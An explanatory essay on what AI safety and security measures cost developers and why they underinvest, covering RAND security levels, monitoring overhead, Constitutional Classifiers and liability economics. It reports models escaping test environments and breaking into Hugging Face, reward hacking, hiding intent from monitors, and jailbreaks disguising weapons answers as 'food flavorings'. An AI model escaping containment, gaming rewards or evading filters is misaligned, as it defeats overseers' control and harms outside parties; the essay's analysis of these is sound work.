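# Whether AI companies will pay for costly safety and security measures, and how safety researchers try to persuade them

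## What AI companies are asked to do, and who pays

An AI company planning a large training run can start now or first spend several weeks securing the computers the run will use. Starting now gets the finished model to customers sooner, but waiting makes it less likely that someone steals the model or that the model does damage during training. Much of the argument about what AI safety should cost is about choices like this one. Any *frontier developer* can face them. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

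OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, after its models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success) for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published that account on August 18. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

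Researchers and governments want developers to secure their training computers, protect their models from theft, control the AI systems used inside the company, and limit what customers can do with a model.

### Theft, control and customer limits

A thief would want the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Someone who stole the weights of such a model would avoid nearly all of that cost. They would need only computers to run it on and knowledge of its internal layout, which the weights might reveal. Protecting the weights is largely familiar security work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes reducing the number of staff and automated accounts with permanent access to the weights, and setting the company's computing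 clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

Control inside the company matters because developers now use their own models as programmers and research assistants, often with access to internal systems. These models may be *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic saw a mild case in February 2026, when a model in training learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers to its answers. *Control measures* such as monitoring, restricted access and isolation are meant to limit harm even if a model is misaligned, and developers can use them without first finding out which models are. At OpenAI, automated monitors watch what the models do and page staff about serious alarms. If the staff cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, the company expects them to pause the activity.

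Limits on customers are more like a pharmacist refusing to sell certain medicines without a prescription. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds filters that check its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's filters, for example, block attempts to have Claude write malicious software.

These limits hold only if the weights are secure. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, compared refusals to a guard on the front door, whom a thief can avoid by taking the weights through the back and then training the refusals away. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey described how the nonprofit Palisade Research removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Theft would also defeat control measures, because the thief could choose not to use them.

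OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers much the same safeguards but sorts them by stage: containment during research, close monitoring while staff use the model, and protection against misuse after release.

A developer can justify its safeguards with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated use. For example, before a lift opens, an engineer uses the load, the strength of the cable and the brake tests to show that it is safe for eight people. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft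 or nuclear plants.

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to have specified safeguards in place, or to pause, once a model reaches a specified capability. Painter, policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, gives a common example: if a model can guide a novice through developing a biological weapon, the developer needs strong assurance that the model will refuse to do so and that nobody can steal its weights.

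### RAND's five security levels

Whether an AI company is secure against theft depends on who is trying to steal from it, so RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the kind of attacker it should stop. The descriptions below follow Jeffrey's account of the scale.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Individuals making random attempts | An amateur trying common passwords |
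| SL2 | Opportunists who attack many targets at once | Ransomware gangs, mass phishing emails |
| SL3 | Capable groups with no state behind them | Lapsus$, the hackers who stole source code from Nvidia and Microsoft |
| SL4 | Weaker states, or strong states with other priorities | A Chinese operation that ranks the company 400th on its list of targets |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when they badly want the weights | An effort like the Chinese theft of plans for the F-35 fighter |

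To build the scale, RAND's researchers listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. They interviewed 32 experts, some from frontier developers and some from government, and used their estimates of how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. The researchers then assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. The experts agreed much more closely about ordinary criminals than about states, so the defences assigned to SL4 and SL5 are less certain than those at lower levels. RAND also suspects that its estimates are too low, because most operations by the strongest states never become public.

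The scale covers only the theft of model weights. A developer could reach SL5 and still have a misaligned model, or sell a dangerous one to the public. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds a parallel five-level scale for protecting model-building know-how, some of which can leak in a short conversation.

Jeffrey's guess in early 2024 was that most developers stood somewhere between SL2 and SL3. Nearly three years later, Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, relays a Financial Times report that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that Anthropic disputes the assessments because RAND made them without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic itself conceded in its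 August 2026 risk report that its security would not stop state hackers using advanced techniques. The companies have made progress, but the steps on the scale are very large. Anthropic's security team, for example, grew from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024.

### Four kinds of cost

The *safety tax* is what a developer gives up to make a system safer. This can mean spending more money and computing power, accepting delays and slower daily work, or losing capability or sales, and the burden does not always fall on the same people. The *safety budget* is the largest safety tax a developer will accept, in the same way that a driver may accept ten extra minutes to keep to the speed limit but refuse an hour.

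Computing power is the easiest cost to measure. Monitors are often AI models themselves, and they use chips that could be training the next model or serving customers. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Developers sometimes also discard finished work. In February 2026, Anthropic threw away three days of training after signs that the model was cheating on its tasks. The developer pays these costs at first. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company would not pass its monitoring costs directly to customers, and eWeek predicted in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* that they would reduce profit margins instead. The developer also gets some of the benefit, because a monitor may catch a model tampering with the company's own systems. The rest of the benefit goes to outsiders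 such as Hugging Face, which an escaped model might otherwise attack.

When a release is delayed, the developer loses sales and perhaps its lead, and customers wait longer for the product. The delay also holds up safety researchers, whose experiments run on the same computers. OpenAI tried to limit the disruption to them by moving its safety and alignment work into the newly secured environments first. The delay benefits anyone a badly tested model would have harmed, and it gives rivals time to catch up.

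Security measures slow down employees' daily work. Engineers have to request access to files they used to open freely, and researchers have to wait for someone to check outside software before they install it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official quoted by Mehta, wants developers to cut systems off from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict what employees can see, all of which could slow model development. These measures protect the company's trade secrets and make the public safer from what a thief could do with a stolen model. But employees feel the inconvenience every day and don't see the thefts that the measures prevent.

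Blocking dangerous uses can make a product less capable or reduce sales, because a filter that stops criminals will also stop some honest customers. Security specialists need to study attacks to defend networks, which is partly why Anthropic gives some partners a version of its models with weaker safeguards. Companies also give up products they could have built when they move staff to safety and security. In 2026 Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features, a loss for both the company and the customers who wanted them. Much of the benefit of blocking malicious software goes to people whose computers it would have infected, many of whom have never paid Anthropic.

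Economists call this kind of effect an *externality*, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision, such as factory smoke that settles on the neighbours' washing. The externality is one reason to expect developers to spend too little on safety and security.

### Cannot, does not believe, will not pay

An AI developer may leave out a safety measure because no available measure suits its systems, because it thinks the harm is very unlikely, or because it knows the risk and would rather keep the money. These cases look the same from outside, but each calls for a different response. A better measure would work on the first developer, an independent assessment of the risk on the second, and a fine on the third.

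SL5 is the clearest case of a standard that developers *cannot* yet meet, since none can simply buy it this year. Jeffrey cites RAND's suggestion that some of the necessary research might take as long as five years, and Painter reports a debate about whether a company can hold off a determined state at all, or for how long. Research helps, and so do resources that only governments have. Rosen wants the US government to give developers classified threat assessments and specialist expertise.

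Other developers *do not believe* that they need the measure. Painter says companies often ask whether a worrying test result shows any danger beyond what a novice could already manage with a Google search. That is a reasonable question that evidence can answer. If-then commitments suit these developers well, since a company that is right that the danger is remote never has to add the safeguards.

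A company may also accept that AI is risky in general but doubt that a particular activity is. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI monitored the training runs and internal uses that it considered most dangerous, but not some other runs in which models used tools. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the fact. Both companies widened their monitoring within weeks of learning that models had reached real outside systems during tests. Since they were evidently able to do this, the most likely explanation is that neither had thought those runs risky enough to need closer monitoring, though cost may also have been a factor.

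Other developers could adopt the measure and accept that the danger is real, but *will not pay*, because the safety tax exceeds their safety budget. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks this explains a good deal of the security gap. Mehta quotes her view that the companies could do "a lot more" and should be required to, and Faisal adds that she sees a mismatch between how they talk about risk and what they spend on security. Jeffrey is somewhat less critical, arguing that companies' own incentives might get them to SL3 and in some cases SL4, but are very unlikely to get them to SL5, partly because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind those that do not. More evidence of danger will not do much to persuade developers that already accept the danger but will not pay; they need a cheaper measure or different incentives.

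In practice the categories overlap. Painter mentions a developer with about 30 employees that might have to stop all its other work and put the whole team on security to meet the stricter requirements. Its founders would probably say they cannot do this. They could, but it might put the company out of business, and the useful response is to lower the cost of meeting the requirements.

The line between what developers cannot do and what they will not pay for also blurs over time. RAND wrote in 2024 that if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would require investments "starting today", well beyond what companies seemed likely to make. A developer that declined to fund the research then can truthfully say in 2026 that SL5 is out of its reach, though its earlier refusal to pay is part of the reason.

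## What safety and security measures cost

In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers. Inference compute is the computing power used to produce a model's answers or actions, rather than to adjust its weights. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference, because a model has to attempt a task before it can earn a reward for it. How much the monitoring adds to OpenAI's total computing depends on how much of that total is the inference it covers.

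Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute, including 30 for inference that it monitors. The monitors need 20% of 30, or 6 units, so the overhead is 6% of the total. If the monitored inference took 80 units, the overhead would be 16%. Outsiders can't calculate the overhead for OpenAI because the company did not say what share of its compute it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out. eWeek described the overhead as a fifth of a computing cluster, which is too high even for a cluster that runs only monitored inference. Such a cluster would need 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of inference, so the monitors would use a sixth of its compute.

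OpenAI also warned that the cost varies a lot between workloads. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, for example to run code. Astra, the more capable model that worried the company that summer, is monitored whenever it uses tools. OpenAI has said that customers will not pay for this directly. The company does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030, so its investors are probably paying for the monitoring for now.

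The money pays for a series of checks. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and send anything suspicious to larger AI investigators, which read the model's reasoning and review all its tool use. These investigators probably account for most of the cost. They will still miss some problems. The Next Web cites earlier OpenAI research in which monitoring a model's reasoning did not eliminate all misbehaviour and could lead the model to hide its intent.

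### How Anthropic's filters became cheaper

Anthropic has measured the cost of its Constitutional Classifiers more thoroughly than OpenAI has measured the cost of its monitoring. The classifiers are AI models that read conversations with Claude and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of rules, the "constitution". For instance, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents.

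*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that the first version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 customer conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's web summary of the paper notes that this rise was not statistically significant. The first version cut the success rate of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%.

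A year later, Anthropic reported in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that a new version added only about 1% to the compute needed for Claude Opus 4 and refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or one in 2,000. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four designs on the way to that result. The compute column below shows each design's compute as a percentage of what the earlier filters used, not of what Claude uses.

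| Design | Compute used by the filters (earlier design = 100) | Serious breaches per million attempts | Customer queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate filters for questions and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, costlier one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final design, which also reads Claude's internal activity | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

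A serious breach here means an attack that got usable answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons. Such breaches are rare, and the figure for the final design is based on a single successful attack in about 198,000 attempts.

The fall in compute looks solid. If the old filters added 23.7%, 3.5% of that is a little under 1%, which fits Anthropic's own figure. The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic says they fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the earlier design, it refused only 0.073% of queries, and a drop from that rate to 0.05% is only about a third. The refusal rate rose slightly at the last step. Their figures count every query that the filters refused, so some of those refusals may have been correct.

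The first change actually increased the compute the filters needed. Attackers had learned to have Claude disguise its answers, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", and a filter that checked only the answer missed this. A filter that also reads the question can detect the disguise, but the team had to use a larger model to read the answers, which added 50% to the compute.

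The savings came from using the expensive filter less often. A smaller model checks everything and sends about a tenth of it to the larger one. Because the smaller model only flags cases for a second check and never refuses anything itself, it can flag many harmless cases in order to catch the harmful ones. Newer models and more efficient software also cut the cost of the larger filter to a third.

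The team then replaced the smaller model with a *linear probe*, which needs even less computation. Claude already produces a large set of internal numbers at every token, and the probe is a simple formula that uses them to estimate whether the conversation is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues work out that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 calculations per token, whereas running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate filter takes about 8 billion. In the final design, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter. The probe and the larger filter also tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either would alone.

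The 1% leaves out the cost of developing the filters. The paper has 29 authors, and testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final design alone. Anthropic can spread that cost across all of Claude's customers, but a developer with a thousandth of the traffic would find it much harder to justify. Anthropic has published the method, which helps smaller developers.

Anthropic's 1% and OpenAI's 20% are for different tasks, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI is wasteful. Both companies begin with a check of the model's internal activity that takes little compute. But Anthropic's filters detect one kind of subject matter, while OpenAI's investigators have to work out whether a long series of actions amounts to data theft or an attempt to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI's figure was also a first estimate for a new system, so it may well fall.

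### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training. This appeals to companies that publish their models' weights, since anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters. In a hypothetical example, a developer removes cyberattack material, and the model's score on a hacking test falls from 90% to 81%.

That is a loss of 9 percentage points, or a tenth of the original score. This safety tax is unusual because the loss of hacking skill is also the benefit. The model still passes about four-fifths of the test, so the lower score is a small obstacle for criminals who would have used it to break into networks, but a real loss for security specialists who test their own networks. A better measure of the tax would be how much the model lost in ordinary programming and network defence, which can't be inferred from a hacking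 score.

### Why strong security costs researchers' time

Filters and monitors mostly take computing power, while protecting model weights against the strongest states takes time from the people who work on the models. A thief could steal the weights by bribing or threatening any employee who can experiment freely on a model, or by taking over that employee's account. A developer that wants to reach SL4 or SL5, the top two levels on RAND's scale, therefore has to give fewer people access to its models and restrict what those people can do.

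Safety and security measures can slow research by making researchers wait for approval. Suppose a researcher runs one experiment a day, about 20 in a working month, and each depends on the result of the last. If every experiment first takes a day to be approved, the researcher can run only 10, even though each form may take just a few minutes to fill in. The measures would also rule out some experiments entirely, because those experiments need unchecked software or broad access to the newest model.

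Limits on exporting data are a strong defence against the theft of model weights, but they create a particular problem for some research. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes of storage, which, as RAND notes, makes copying them easier to detect or prevent. Under a cap of one gigabyte a day, a thief would need almost three years to remove a single terabyte. That cap would also hinder researchers who study a model's internal activity, because their experiments can produce huge files, and those files may themselves reveal something about the weights.

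A company that is serious about keeping research ideas secret also has to limit which colleagues a researcher can talk to, since ideas can leak in conversation. As a result, teams will sometimes repeat work that another team has already done. The burden is mainly at the higher security levels, because the measures at the lower levels are close to good practice that many developers may already follow, according to RAND.

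Strong security probably hinders safety research more than most other research. Much safety research involves testing the most capable model available to see how it misbehaves, which requires access that strong security restricts. A developer that tightens security gives up some safety research as well as some speed, at least until it has built secure places to do the work.

### Whether SL5 is possible

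In 2024 RAND judged that protecting an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, the standard it calls SL5, was "currently not feasible", according to SecurityWeek. Commercial models have to be online for customers to use them, so most of the industry's business could not meet SL5. To reach it, developers would need new hardware that could decrypt and use the weights without releasing them, and completely isolated networks for training and research. Anthropic has since cited the difficulty of reaching SL5 to defend a change to its safety policy.

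RAND has become more optimistic about securing finished models while they run. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility for this purpose, which a developer could build today with proven technology. The facility would divide its systems into strictly separate parts and use *data diodes*, devices that let information pass in only one direction. But it would have limited outside connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on entry. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would suit a military agency that wants to query a finished model, but not a research team that changes its model and software every day.

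Training at SL5 is harder. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first version of the requirements for data centres. Its *Open Questions* chapter lists several problems that could make the requirements very expensive to meet. One is whether anyone can secure the network links between data centres. If not, staff would have to carry large amounts of data between sites on physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Another is whether chips that meet the security requirements will be available in time.

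Slower research may be the largest burden of SL4 or SL5, but nobody has published a measurement of it. The example of the researcher whose output halves shows how delays add up, but the true slowdown could be a tenth or far more than half. There is also no reliable price for a complete SL5 programme, and developers have not said how many sales they lose when filters turn away honest customers. OpenAI may have come closest to learning how much of researchers' time such measures take. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped many research jobs and then decided one by one whether each could safely resume. It could compare how much work its teams finished before and after, but so far it has described the effect without giving figures.

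### Cheaper with practice, dearer with capability

Evidence from AI companies supports both the expectation that the overhead of safety measures will fall and the expectation that it will rise. Anthropic cut the overhead of its filters from 23.7% to about 1% in a year, while OpenAI found its existing precautions inadequate as its models improved and had to add more. The total overhead is the overhead of monitoring each unit of work multiplied by the share of work that the developer has to monitor. Engineering reduces the overhead per unit, while more capable models increase the share that needs monitoring. In the earlier example, a 20% overhead on 30% of the compute came to 6% of the total. If engineers halve that overhead to 10%, but more dangerous models force the company to monitor 80% of its compute, the total rises to 8%.

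OpenAI's monitoring has already grown in this way. It added its stricter rule for Astra after concluding on August 7 that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", which suggests they will keep growing if the models do.

Watching each unit of work may also become more expensive, because stronger models are better at finding weaknesses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes how the company moved frontier training offline and had its strongest models attack the new defences. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The company can fix these weaknesses, but it will have to repeat the search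 with each stronger model, which takes a lot of compute. Outside attackers will improve too. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to make even attackers with few resources more dangerous, so a defence that is good enough today may not be in two years.

False alarms also become more expensive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that ordinary security monitoring may not keep up with the volume of data in AI systems, and that the value of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing a break-in. Shutting down a cluster in the middle of a frontier training run costs far more than shutting down an office server for an afternoon while someone investigates, and the temptation to keep going grows with the size of the run.

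AI could also make security less burdensome. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon. If an AI reviewer could approve a safe experiment in a minute, researchers would spend much less time waiting, and the company would spend more on computing. That would be a good trade for most developers. But the reviewer would become a target, since anyone who could fool it, including a misaligned model, could get a dangerous experiment approved.

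The evidence that engineering lowers costs is better overall than the evidence that costs are rising, because Anthropic measured the fall and explained how it happened. But Anthropic's evidence comes from a narrow task, blocking help with a few kinds of weapon. Containing a highly capable model is much more open-ended, and the little evidence available suggests that the cost of doing so is rising. OpenAI has not published figures that would show how fast.

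The starting date matters most for buildings and hardware. Thiergart and colleagues argue that work on the parts of SL5 that take longest to prepare must begin now for SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029. Better software cannot quickly make an ordinary data centre secure. The SL5 Task Force (2026), the group behind the standard, wants developers to prepare early enough that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that the industry will reach SL5 by default before AI can automate AI research. Preparing early means paying for secure buildings and special hardware years before anyone knows whether the company will need them, and that spending is easy to cut when money is short.

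## Why a company's own losses justify too little protection

Even a frontier developer with plenty of money and no rivals has reason to spend too little on preventing a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm to other people, and a $10 billion security measure would halve that chance. The measure would reduce the expected harm to society by half a percent of $5 trillion, or $25 billion, well above its cost. But the developer can lose only its own $1 trillion, even if the courts give everything it owns to the victims. The measure would therefore reduce the developer's expected loss by only $5 billion, less than it costs, so the developer declines.

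Everyone in this example judges the risk correctly, but the developer has a safety budget of only $5 billion for a measure that is worth $25 billion to all those affected.

A worse disaster would not change the developer's decision. If the harm were $50 trillion, society would gain $250 billion from the measure, but the developer would still gain only $5 billion. A more likely disaster might change the decision, because halving any risk above 2% would save the developer more than $10 billion. A developer worth more than $2 trillion would also gain more than it spent on the measure.

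### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call people *judgment-proof* if they cannot pay the damages a court awards against them. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of damage like one that does $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

In the model, care costs x, and p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises. If an accident does harm H, the best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)H. An injurer that cares only about average outcomes and has assets A worth less than H minimizes x + p(x)A instead. Each dollar of care saves the injurer less than it saves society, so the injurer stops spending sooner. If its assets are low enough, it takes no care.

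The same limit on losses makes dangerous projects look better to a company than they are. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage. Similarly, the trillion-dollar developer might consider a training run that would earn it $20 billion and carries the original 1% risk. Its expected loss from a disaster is $10 billion, so it goes ahead, although the expected harm is $50 billion. The run might still be good for society if customers and others gained more than $30 billion from the model, but the developer would go ahead either way.

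Full insurance would solve the problem in principle, because the premium would reflect all the expected harm. But the person with $30,000 has little reason to buy it, because seven-tenths of the premium would cover damage they would never have paid for. For the developer, that share would be four-fifths. The developer also could not buy nearly enough cover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the most that any company can insure at about $20 billion, and the combined surplus of US property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion.

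The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it was careless. If a court would accept the $10 billion measure as proper care, buying it would remove the developer's entire expected payment of $10 billion, not just half, and the developer would break even. But the court would have to know what proper care is, which is hard to determine when developers are still working out how to make the technology safe.

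A small opposing effect, which Trout takes from the economist Randolph Beard, encourages companies to take more care. Victims can't claim money that a bankrupt company has already spent on care, so care effectively costs the company slightly less than it spends. For rare disasters this discount hardly matters; in the example it is half a percent of $10 billion, or $50 million. The main effect also seems to occur outside the models, and Trout cites strong evidence of it from studies of environmental damage.

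### Harm that nobody could pay for

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has done the most to apply this reasoning to AI. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. A company that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid the victims' families. A large enough disaster might leave no working courts, and human extinction would leave no one to bring a lawsuit.

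In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil imagines a system that has one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. If a life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure US regulators use, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second, counting only people alive today. A developer worth $1 trillion that would lose everything in either disaster has an expected loss of about $101 million, roughly 1/800 of the total expected harm. Weil wants courts to charge developers for such risks in advance, by adding punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse.

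Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is less worried that the biggest developers are judgment-proof. Trout asked whether they could pay $20 billion, about the limit of commercial insurance. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Small startups probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors, who could have been scared off. That assessment uses 2025 financial data, however, and both companies have grown since.

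These views are compatible, because $20 billion is small next to the disasters that concern Weil. At $10 million a life, it would cover 2,000 deaths, while a million deaths would cost $10 trillion. Even the four giants were worth only a few trillion dollars each when Trout wrote. Their owners might also expect to lose less than that, since governments can't credibly promise to let a critical industry fail. If the owners of the trillion-dollar developer expected a rescue to preserve half its value, the $10 billion measure would be worth only $2.5 billion to them.

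### The Gordon-Loeb model

Companies can also end up with too little security by following sensible advice about their own budgets. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents a widely cited model of how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, which for an AI developer could be its model weights.

The model starts with the chance that someone attacks, the chance that the attack succeeds, and the company's loss if it does. The chance of success before any new spending is the *vulnerability*, v. Multiplying the chance of an attack by the loss gives L, so the expected loss is vL. The company then spends an amount z on security, which lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), the *breach-probability function*. Each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. The company's net benefit is

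[v − S(z, v)]L − z

and the company should keep spending until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

A hypothetical developer is certain to face an attack on its weights. The attack has a 50% chance of success, and a theft would cost the developer $4 billion, so its expected loss is $2 billion. In one of the simplest functions that Gordon and Loeb consider, S = v/(1 + z), v is the chance of theft before any additional security spending, and S is the chance after the developer spends z billion dollars. The first $1 billion therefore halves the chance of theft. A theft would also do $14 billion of damage to outsiders, which the developer leaves out of its own calculation.

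| Spending on security | Chance of theft | Developer's expected loss plus spending | Everyone's expected loss plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $2.00 billion | $9.00 billion |
| $0.41 billion | 35% | $1.83 billion | $6.78 billion |
| $1 billion | 25% | $2.00 billion | $5.50 billion |
| $2 billion | 17% | $2.67 billion | $5.00 billion |
| $3 billion | 12.5% | $3.50 billion | $5.25 billion |

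The developer does best by spending about $414 million and accepting a 35% chance that someone steals its weights. Society would do best if the developer spent $2 billion, nearly five times as much. If a security chief asked for the $2 billion, the finance department would win the argument, because the company's own figures don't justify spending that much.

The model's best-known result is Gordon and Loeb's proof that, for two broad families of breach-probability functions, a company should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of its expected loss on security. Here, that limit is $736 million. The best amount is often much lower, and with the function in the table it never exceeds 25% of the expected loss.

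In one of the two families, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the company should not try. In one example, the company spends nothing if the vulnerability is below about 10% or above about 70%. A developer that believes it cannot keep out a determined state could use the same reasoning to spend its whole security budget on keeping out criminals.

The 37% limit rests on assumptions that fit an ordinary company better than a frontier developer. In the model, the company faces a single threat and makes a single decision. Later work has extended this. For example, *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks that come in clusters. The company also cares only about average losses, so a 1% chance of losing $1 billion is as bad as a certain loss of $10 million. And it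 already has basic security, so new spending brings some benefit from the first dollar, whereas a developer has to pay for most of an SL5 data centre before it protects anything. Gordon and Loeb recognised that large fixed costs could push spending above the limit or lead the company to spend nothing. They also wrote that they did not intend the model for catastrophic losses.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit holds for every function that meets their basic conditions, and it does not. Kjell Hausken found the first exceptions, but only by changing the conditions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, then found exceptions that meet the original ones. In these, a company can remove a threat completely for a fixed sum b, and spending a smaller amount z lowers the chance of a breach from v to v(1 − z/b)^k. If k is 3, the best amount to spend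 can be as much as 44% of the expected loss, and as k falls towards 2 it can approach 50%. As k falls towards 1 it can approach 100%, though this breaks a technical condition about how smooth the function is.

For AI, the exact percentage matters less than the fact that it is a percentage of the company's own expected loss. No version justifies spending more than that loss, so under any of them the developer in the table would spend at most $2 billion, even if a theft would do a hundred times as much damage to everyone else.

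*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) presents a newer model, of companies that deploy AI, in which leaving out other people's losses can reduce spending on AI-specific defence to nothing. Spending depends on the AI's capability multiplied by the company's loss from a breach. If the result is 1 or less, the company spends nothing on this defence. If it is 4, the company spends one unit for every unit of AI it deploys. Suppose the result is 0.8 when a company counts only its own losses, and outsiders would lose four times as much as the company. Counting everyone's losses would raise the result to 4, so it would be best for society if the company spent one unit on defence for every unit of AI, but the company has no reason to spend anything.

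### Customers cannot see what they are buying

Customers could make up some of the difference by paying more for better security, if they could recognise it. Suppose a developer has 1,000 business customers, each willing to pay an extra $2 million a year if the developer is protected at SL4 instead of SL3, and the improvement costs $1 billion a year. If the customers could check, the developer would make an extra $1 billion a year. But they can't, so the developer could raise its prices without improving its security and keep the full $2 billion. Customers who suspect this will refuse to pay more, and then the developer has no reason to improve.

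Specialists have trouble checking too, as the dispute between Anthropic and RAND shows. The absence of known thefts is weak evidence of good security, because the most capable thieves may leave no trace. In the product safety research that Trout reviews, companies take less care the less their customers can see. Independent certificates can help, and insurers have a financial reason to check what they insure, but some precautions are easier to check than others. In Shavell's example, an insurer can confirm that a power company has installed a safety device much more easily than it can tell how well the company trains its operators. Similarly, it is easier to verify that an AI developer locks its server room than that its researchers are careful with their passwords.

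Better information would mainly reduce harm to customers. A bank that uses Claude has reason to care whether hackers can read its data, but much less reason to pay to stop a thief from using Claude's weights against a hospital. Trout finds that market pressure does much less to prevent accidents that harm third parties than accidents that harm customers. In 2025, Trout gave the example of a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. The following summer, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face.

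### When self-interest is enough

A company that can pay for all the harm it might cause doesn't have a judgment-proof problem. If the worst case were $500 billion of harm and the courts worked well, a trillion-dollar developer would have to pay for all of it, and so would value safety measures as highly as society does.

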